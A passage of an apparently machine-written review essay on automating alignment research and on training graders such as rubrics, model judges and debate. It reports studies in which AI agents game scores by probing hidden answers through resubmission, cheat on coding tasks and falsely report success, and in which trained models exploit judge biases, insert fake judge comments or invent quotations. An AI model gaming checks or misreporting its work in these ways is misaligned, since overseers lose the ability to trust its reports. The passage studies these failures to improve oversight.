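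Automated research would be worse than human research only if something else added hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. Agents may make mistakes no human would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may also produce so much work that reviewers hurry, or rely on arguments that humans can't follow. These explanations are plausible, but there is still little evidence for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time. The testers caught those failures, so the figures are better evidence that agents cut corners on hard tasks than that people would fail to notice.

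### Outcomes that are unsafe to observe

In most sciences, researchers eventually discover hidden errors when later experiments fail or a product doesn't work. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, argues that alignment research may lack this correction. The most direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to deploy it, but if it turns out to be misaligned, it may be too late to act on the result.

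Griffin compares this with medicine, where testing a drug on patients is informative but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effects in people. Capability researchers face a milder version of this choice. A research idea is hard to judge on its own, but a company can try it and see whether benchmark scores or profits go up. Taking these measurements is usually safe, though the resulting system might be dangerous.

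The results of the cancer trials described earlier were slow, but a funder willing to wait could eventually get them. Waiting longer or spending more doesn't help when an outcome is unsafe to observe.

The argument is weaker for today's systems, because companies can observe many alignment failures without disaster. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they worry that systems more capable than people might behave well until a failure is catastrophic. Trial and error on today's models therefore helps more if their failures resemble those of later models. Researchers can learn from dangerous behaviour only if it appears in mild forms before systems are able to hide it.

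### Nine agents and a score

Anthropic has tried automating a piece of alignment research that can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The setup is meant to resemble a future in which humans have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

The score was the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent using only the weak model's answers has recovered three quarters of the gap, so it scores 0.75.

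The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent time.

The comparison favours the agents, which had far more working hours than the two researchers and could submit answers for scoring without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test, so 0.97 is probably too high. But the agents' lead is so large that these advantages are unlikely to explain all of it.

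The agents also found ways to game the score, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some changed a single uncertain prediction, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out the correct answer. On a coding task where the strong model was supposed to learn to recognise correct programs, agents ran the programs instead, which gives the right answers but doesn't show how to learn from a weak supervisor. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

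The agents' ideas had mixed results elsewhere. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then used the company's production systems to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 earlier, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly, and they tried only one version.

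The score did not measure whether a method would run efficiently on the company's hardware or fit its existing systems. Wen and colleagues could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers, which they hid from the agents. People supervising a system smarter than themselves would not have those answers, and their own mistakes might not resemble those of a small language model. The experiment is good evidence that agents can make rapid progress once someone has turned an alignment problem into a score, but much weaker evidence that they can solve the problem the score represents.

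### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took more care over this in a larger follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten failures with existing public benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to harmful requests. Each team worked for up to 48 hours and used three to five benchmarks for its failure.

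For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 40 per cent with an ordinary average but scores zero with this one. The agents therefore couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

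For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements mostly held up in long conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

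In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is an impressive result on a large modern model, although Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise that score. It still suggests that alignment research need not lag behind wherever researchers can build good tests.

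Chen and colleagues also checked whether the methods damaged the models' general abilities. A method passed if the model did not get significantly worse on any of three tests. Because each test was short, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but probably not all ten. The agents earned nothing for keeping scores higher than they needed to pass, so they may have achieved some of the safety gains by sacrificing the models' ability to follow instructions, which the researchers measured only roughly.

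The agents needed fast trials to succeed. Each method took about 30 minutes to train, so five agents could try 150 methods in two days. Chen and colleagues point out that more serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods. Failures that nobody has noticed yet would have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues accept that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

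### Better test scores without better behaviour

Improvement on one alignment test may not extend beyond that test. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to others. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a study of older Claude models. One of their tests gave a model fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Training the model on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour.

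A team with only the test to go by would have considered this training a success, and an automated researcher rewarded for improving the test score would have had no reason to look further. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from training that looked less like the test. They taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero.

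This is encouraging because it suggests that models can learn something more general than how to pass a particular test. But researchers recognised the difference only because they had other measurements, from audits, to compare. Those audits are proxies too, and they would be less useful as an independent check if an agent also worked to raise the audit scores.

### Is checking research easier than doing it?

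Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who later worked on the experiment with nine agents, was optimistic in his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argued that work is easier to check than to do in many fields, not just in puzzles such as Wei's sudoku. He claimed that this is true of alignment research, and that humans could therefore use AI to produce more of it than they could produce themselves.

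Leike expected AI assistants to help humans with the checking. A person may not find a bug in a large program, but can often confirm one that an assistant points out. Leike proposed building this up in stages, with humans using assistants they can check to help them check harder work. He admitted that it would be difficult to know when to trust an assistant, and that checking work is not always easier than doing it. For instance, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature.

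Leike also described a way to test whether AI assistance works. Researchers take a real answer, plant a subtle flaw in it, and see whether people find the flaw more often with an AI assistant than without one. Planting the flaw gives the researchers a right answer to grade against. In an experiment with summaries of texts, people found more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model. But when an audience member asked about the results, Leike agreed that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

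The work on automated researchers gives his argument some support. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have. But a task can be easier to check than to do and still be too hard to check reliably. The amount of work to check also matters. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, and a person who spent one hour on each would need 40 weeks of full-time work to check them all.

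Leike's argument also works best when there is a particular flaw to point to. In the earlier example, none of the ten studies has a flaw, and the danger comes from an assumption they all share. According to Bowkis and colleagues, methods that break a judgement into smaller parts, including debates between two models, don't yet handle shared assumptions well. An assistant could still help by asking what would happen if the shared theory were wrong, but someone has to know how likely that is, and experts may disagree.

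### Will companies solve the problem anyway?

Carlsmith has a different reason for hope. Companies want AI systems to design products, plan business strategies and find treatments for cancer, all of which are hard to grade, so they will spend heavily on better ways to evaluate such work. Alignment researchers can use what the companies learn. Difficulties with grading would also slow capability research, which needs good judgement as well as high scores.

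There are already signs of this, such as the data companies that pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to write tests for their own kinds of work. The reply is strongest for what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research, in which researchers run experiments and check predictions, much as biologists do. He thinks humans have a good record of evaluating such work. He is less confident about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or judging what a body of evidence implies about safety, which depends mostly on thinking and arguing. He proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to find out how far AI can be trusted with the rest.

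Carlsmith himself sees limits to this hope. Mistakes in commercial work may matter less, and companies may solve the grading problem only after AI progress has become very fast. Griffin's argument also suggests that a grading method that works well in business might still fail on claims about superintelligence. A company can wait a few years to see which business strategies made money, then use those results to correct its method for grading them. Nobody could safely correct a method for grading claims about superintelligence in the same way.

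Bowkis and colleagues see a similar problem with training agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that they become good at designing new ones. If nobody can grade the new tests, nobody can measure how much skill has transferred. The researchers suggest practising on problems with known answers, such as research finished after a model's training data ends, or questions that experts can check but other people can't. If an evaluation method helped non-experts reach the experts' answers across many subjects, there would be better reason to trust it in alignment research.

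Leike and Carlsmith are probably right that much alignment research can be automated, and the experiments at Anthropic support them. Their replies are less convincing for the final judgement about whether a new system is safe, because that judgement combines many pieces of evidence and may be impossible to test directly.

### Would automated research only improve benchmarks?

The argument so far has assumed that AI can easily speed up capability research. Reed (2026) doubts this in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that a data centre full of AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would raise benchmark scores without producing a system that is good at everything.

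Reed's first reason is that AI systems get good at what they practise. Engineers build training tasks one at a time to fix particular weaknesses, and he sees little evidence that the improvements carry over to many other tasks. He also thinks the data for most kinds of practice don't exist. The internet is full of computer code, but for most other jobs it has only advice and commentary rather than records of people doing the work.

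Reed argues that the isolated researchers couldn't create the missing data either, because much of it comes from how other people react. A company learns whether customers want a product by selling it. Without such results, the AI researchers would have only their own benchmarks to judge whether a new model was better. Reed points to METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass a popular coding benchmark.

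That finding supports Reed less than he suggests, because METR also saw code quality improve and had only weak evidence that the gap was growing. The transfer experiments described earlier also count against a strict version of his first reason. But skills improved less through transfer than through direct practice, so he could be right that isolated research would leave large gaps.

### Progress at Anthropic has doubled, on well-specified tasks

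METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how fast automated research is going. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

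The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

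Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's finding is hard to use against Reed for the same reason. Reed expects benchmark scores to rise quickly, and an index of benchmarks can't show whether other abilities are keeping up. In METR's own tests, models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Anthropic also isn't cut off from the economy, since it sells Claude to many customers and can learn from how they use it. METR's finding does show that AI can already speed up graded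 research a great deal. Reed's argument might have seemed to remove that part of the worry about alignment.

### How much depends on judgement

If AI progress becomes twice as fast, AI may have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If each contributes one unit of progress a year and computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods instead of one.

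Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress is proportional to the square root of both labour and experiments, tripling it without more experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times.

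These figures are rough, but they bear on how much of research is judgement, which is hard to grade. If AI left judgement at human speed, and judgement took up a fifth of researchers' time, their work could become at most five times as fast, however quickly AI did everything else. A tenfold speed-up would therefore mean either that judgement takes up less than a tenth of researchers' time or that AI is already helping with it.

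The same arithmetic shows how alignment research could fall behind. Suppose judgement takes up 20 per cent of the time in capability research and 50 per cent in alignment research, and AI makes all the other work 20 times as fast:

| How much AI speeds up judgement | Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 times | 11.1 times | 6.7 times |
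| 20 times | 20 times | 20 times |

The shares are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Alignment research falls furthest behind when AI helps least with judgement, and it catches up fully only if AI speeds up judgement as much as everything else. Forecasters who agree about coding and benchmarks can therefore still differ widely on AI progress because they make different assumptions about judgement. The table also doesn't account for the quality of judgement. If agents reach conclusions about safety 20 times as fast but make the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, alignment research would only appear to keep up.

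Companies could also narrow the gap by slowing capability research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September so that safety measures could catch up. METR was still conducting its assessment at the time.

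## Grading open-ended work with rubrics, model judges and debate

Alignment research would be less likely to fall behind if developers could train models to make good judgements, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Developers have therefore begun building graders for work that has no answer key. Most of these graders are language models. Some score an answer against a list of criteria, and others read a debate about the answer and judge which side is right.

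### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring open-ended work. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training question its own rubric. A language model wrote the criteria from a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a second model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is

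r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The training algorithm then uses this reward as it would use a score from an answer key.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give, in the first four hours, to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table scores three made-up answers on five of the question's seven criteria:

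| Criterion (weight) | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours (1.0) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Applies the formula (1.0) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the problem at first (0.7) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 (0.7) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the test results indicate severe acidosis (0.3) | No | Yes | Yes |
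| **Reward** | **0.46** | **0.54** | **1.00** |

Answer A is two sentences long and gives the right dose. Answer B scores higher because it lists more facts, even though a doctor who followed it would give all 780 units, more than five times the recommended dose. Raising the weight on the dose above 1.3 would put A ahead again.

Suppose Answer C, which meets every criterion, also includes the dangerous advice that the patient needs no more blood tests. Changing the weights can't lower its score, because none of the five criteria is about further tests.

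### Rubrics compared with a single mark

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same with about 20,000 science questions. In their main comparison, the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, read each answer without a rubric and gave it a mark from 1 to 10. The best rubric method beat this by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

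The HealthBench gain may be overstated, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. A model that had learned to write what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well on both, even if its answers were no better. GPQA-Diamond questions have right answers, so the smaller gain there is more convincing.

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and varied what the judge could see:

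| What guided the judge's mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced 7.8 of the 12 points gained by the best method, so much of the benefit came from already having a good answer. The third row is the better guide for work where nobody has one. It is still 8.1 points above the first, but a model that writes medical criteria unaided draws on knowledge that doctors worked out long ago, which is help it would not have with a new research question.

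In the best method, the judge read the rubric and then gave a single mark out of ten instead of using the weighted sum, so the mark could reflect faults that no criterion named.

### Judges that give undeserved credit

A rubric score can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the trained model's answers to separate test questions. On medicine, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. If the training judge had been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen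 and fallen together.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues leave a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no trick works every time. All answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria so that they can be compared fairly. Late in training, the stronger judge gave the largest model 30.1 on medicine and 57.4 on science, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 for training on the full rubric, which is already a stronger method than using an unguided mark.

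The remedy slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even in the better of the two science runs, the score fell 16 points from its peak. Ordinary training had peaked at 67.5, so a developer who stopped at that peak would have done better than one who kept training with the remedy. But identifying the peak required the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much to run.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the improvement was undeserved. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and asked three leading models from different companies whether it deserved that credit. They counted the credit as undeserved only if all three said no:

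| Training judge | Undeserved share of new credit, medicine | Undeserved share of new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39 to 65 per cent | Rose from 63 to 75 per cent |
| Strong | 15 to 21 per cent throughout | 19 to 28 per cent throughout |

A stronger judge helped a great deal. The weaker judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the stronger one, and the model trained on its grades lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain by the end. But both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

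Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model panel's score. In the runs trained with the weak judge, that judge's own score could not serve as a warning, because it kept rising until the end or very nearly so.

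Comparing two judges catches gaming only if the model doesn't learn to fool both. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the training judge reasoned before deciding, and the trained model's answers also fooled the stronger judge used as a check. Those answers won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative writing test. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi also reviewed a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

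### Planting a known bias

Real model judges have many biases at once. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) mentions judges' preference for their own writing and for answers in a particular position. When a judge has several biases, it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited, or when the model started exploiting it.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to find a feature sooner if good answers already had it. In two of the six runs, the exploitation began after step 400, so a trial that ended at step 400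 would have missed it.

Training with an unaltered judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. According to Gupta and Joshi, an AI agent that read the training records without knowing the planted bias flagged all six runs.

### Faults that the rubric doesn't mention

Even a perfect judge would give answer C in the bicarbonate example full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model trained with the strong judge. They asked the three-model panel to compare its answers with those of the original model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, the panel's ratings without the rubric were:

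| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6 per cent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training the answers became nearly three times as long. As they met more of the criteria for including things, they contained more false claims, so a doctor would have more errors to find even though the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

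The undeserved credit the weak judge gave was gaming, since the model earned points for things it hadn't done. Much of this second problem is displacement, because the answers did become more complete but got worse on qualities the rubric gave little or no weight.

The panel's verdict depends partly on its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judges that had no rubric to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but someone who valued thoroughness more might have preferred the trained model more often. The judges were also models, and doctors might have disagreed with them.

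Adding criteria about what to avoid could improve a rubric, but its writer has to foresee the mistakes first. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all of these "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2. They suspect that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which errors would matter. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing faults in a rubric before training starts, which could catch some of these gaps.

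### Debate

In a debate, a second model looks for faults after seeing the answer, so nobody has to list them in advance. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, in the paper with the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.) Each debate works as follows:

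1. The model solves a difficult mathematics problem and shows its solution.
2. The same model, now playing the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. It has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

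Training improves the model in both roles at once. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because it has right answers. They kept these answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure accuracy. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with an answer key. Debate therefore closed 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

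The gain of two percentage points is small, but the gap widened as training continued. Without a critic, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On a fuzzy task, developers couldn't tell when accuracy peaked, so a method that holds its gains would be worth more than a two-point improvement.

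Debate also helped when the judge was much weaker. Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. A single critique no longer kept its verdicts reliable, but adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost back to the level of a debate with the normal judge.

The critic can game the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every debate. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations. The researchers had told some critics to admit when a solution was correct, but late in training they rarely did, because training rewarded them only for winning. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They also cite another team's experiment in which debate raised accuracy while this kind of gaming got worse.

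A drawback of word limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. That could matter more outside mathematics, since showing that medical advice emphasises the wrong risk may take a longer argument than showing that a step in a calculation is wrong. The judge in this experiment could also solve about two thirds of the problems itself. And since the solver and critic were the same model, they may share the kind of blind spot that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits extend to work without checkable answers.

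### Errors that slow learning and errors that redirect it

A grader's error rate is a poor guide to the harm its errors will do. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, took an accurate checker for arithmetic problems and added one kind of mistake at a time:

| Mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects some correct answers at random | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
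| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Much slower; one model learned to answer in Chinese |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

Wrongly rejecting good answers mostly slows learning, as long as some good answers are still accepted. Wrongly accepting answers can change what the model learns, and how much depends on what the model has to do to earn the undeserved reward. If the word "Certainly" earns it, the model can add that word to the start of a sound solution, but rewarding "python" led the model to write computer code and make up the result.

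A grader that makes fewer errors can do more damage. A grader that accepted wrong answers only on one side of the correct number let through fewer of them than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage, probably because it taught the model to err consistently in one direction.

For rubrics, this suggests that a judge does less harm by missing a valid point because of unusual wording than by accepting a vaguely related point. But judges tend to make the second mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's grading of science answers and found that 19.8 per cent of its decisions were wrong acceptances and only 4.4 per cent were wrong rejections.

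Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when wrong acceptances make a model worse. If the grader accepts a share *p* of answers, and a share *q* of those are wrong, then *p*(1 − *q*) of all answers are both accepted and correct. Suppose training raises *p* from 60 to 80 per cent and *q* from 20 to 50 per cent. The reward goes up by 20 points, but correct answers fall from 48 to 40 per cent. In general, correctness falls during training whenever

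*p* × (growth of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth of *p*)

The left side is what the model loses as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is what it gains from having more answers accepted. Moya and colleagues assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer, so their result covers only the error of accepting wrong answers, which redirects learning.

They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

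Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect the problem for certain from the record of such a training run. The grader would give the same scores, and training would proceed in the same way, whether all the accepted answers were correct or half of them were wrong. Information from outside the grader can distinguish the two cases. In their experiment, revealing the true correctness of a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to reach 95.2 per cent correct.

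The proof limits Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign to cases where models behave as they did in those runs. The sign measures progress towards the rubric, so it also can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

### Does displacement shrink or move?

Rubrics probably make easily graded tasks less likely to displace harder-to-grade ones. Once a medical question has a rubric, it can compete with mathematics for training time. Rubrics can also help within mathematics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

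Within a task, effort then shifts towards the qualities the rubric names. The harm depends on whether these compete with the qualities it leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, conciseness suffered most, while safety hardly changed. An answer can't easily cover every relevant fact and stay short. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, an incomplete rubric did much less damage than one with reversed criteria, which cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9.

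An overall mark might protect qualities that the rubric doesn't name, much as managers' rough ratings seem to have protected the quality of teaching in the Pakistani schools. That would favour Gunjal and colleagues' best method, in which the judge reads the rubric but gives one mark. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on weighted sums, as did Yang and colleagues, so their results don't show whether an overall mark would have prevented the long, cluttered answers. But an overall mark might be easier to game, since the judge doesn't have to justify each point.

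Model judges can't settle this, because they may have the same biases as the judge used in training. A better test would have experts compare answers on qualities the rubric leaves out, without knowing which model wrote each answer. For example, one group of doctors could list the qualities that matter in a medical answer, and researchers could put a random half of them into the rubric. They would then train one copy of a model on the weighted sum of its rubric scores, another on an overall mark guided by the rubric, and a third on an overall mark given without a rubric.

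A second group of doctors would compare each copy's answers with the original model's on every quality, including the half left out of the rubric. If doctors could recognise the trained copies by their longer answers, the researchers could add equally long answers from an untrained model. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small effect, such as doctors preferring the trained copy 45 per cent of the time instead of 50, they would need about 780 comparisons per quality, or 130 hours of a doctor's time at ten minutes each. If the qualities in the rubric improved while the others got worse, and the copy trained without a rubric showed no such split, the rubric would have shifted the displacement from between tasks to between qualities of the same task.

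## Combining cheap grades with expert checks and slow outcomes

Doctors can read only a few of the answers that a model writes during training. Programs and model judges can score the rest at almost no cost, but less reliably. Combining expert and automated grading could let developers and funders afford to grade some neglected work.

### Correcting a cheap grader with a random sample

Suppose a coding system writes 1,000 programs and 62 per cent of them pass the tests. Experts then examine a random sample of 100, of which 60 passed the tests, and accept only 32. In the sample, the pass rate overstates the experts' acceptance rate by 28 percentage points. Subtracting 28 from 62 gives an estimate that experts would accept 34 per cent of all 1,000.

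Statisticians call this **prediction-powered inference**, after the 2023 paper of the same name. The estimate is right on average no matter how the tests err, because the random sample measures their error.

The experts' 32 per cent would also have been right on average, so the tests add only precision, and here they add little. If the experts accepted no program that failed the tests, the margin of error falls from about 9 points to about 8. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this by adjusting how much weight the test results get. The best weight in this example is about a half, which brings the margin down to 7 points. Experts working alone would have to check about 140 programs to do as well. Better tests would help much more. If the tests had wrongly passed 5 programs in the sample instead of 28, the margin would be about 4 points.

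*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains why model judges need this kind of correction. The judges tend to rate everything similarly and avoid the extremes, so their scores alone are biased, while a small set of human ratings alone is too noisy. But a judge that often disagrees with people doesn't save them much time. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68 per cent of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If people preferred each side equally often and there were no ties, adding the judge's ratings would make 100 human judgements as informative as about 116 on their own. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of expert labels a study needs, and they show no saving when the cheap scores are uninformative.

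The method therefore reduces cost by an amount that depends on the cheap grader. It doesn't shorten delays or correct experts' mistakes. It also requires a random sample. If experts checked only the programs that looked suspicious, they would find more errors than usual and the correction would be too large. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets researchers choose the next human comparison based on earlier ones, but notes that most such methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance.

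A correction can also go out of date. After more training on the tests, the system might still pass 62 per cent of them while experts accepted far fewer of its programs than before. The experts would then have to check a new sample.

### Random audits during training

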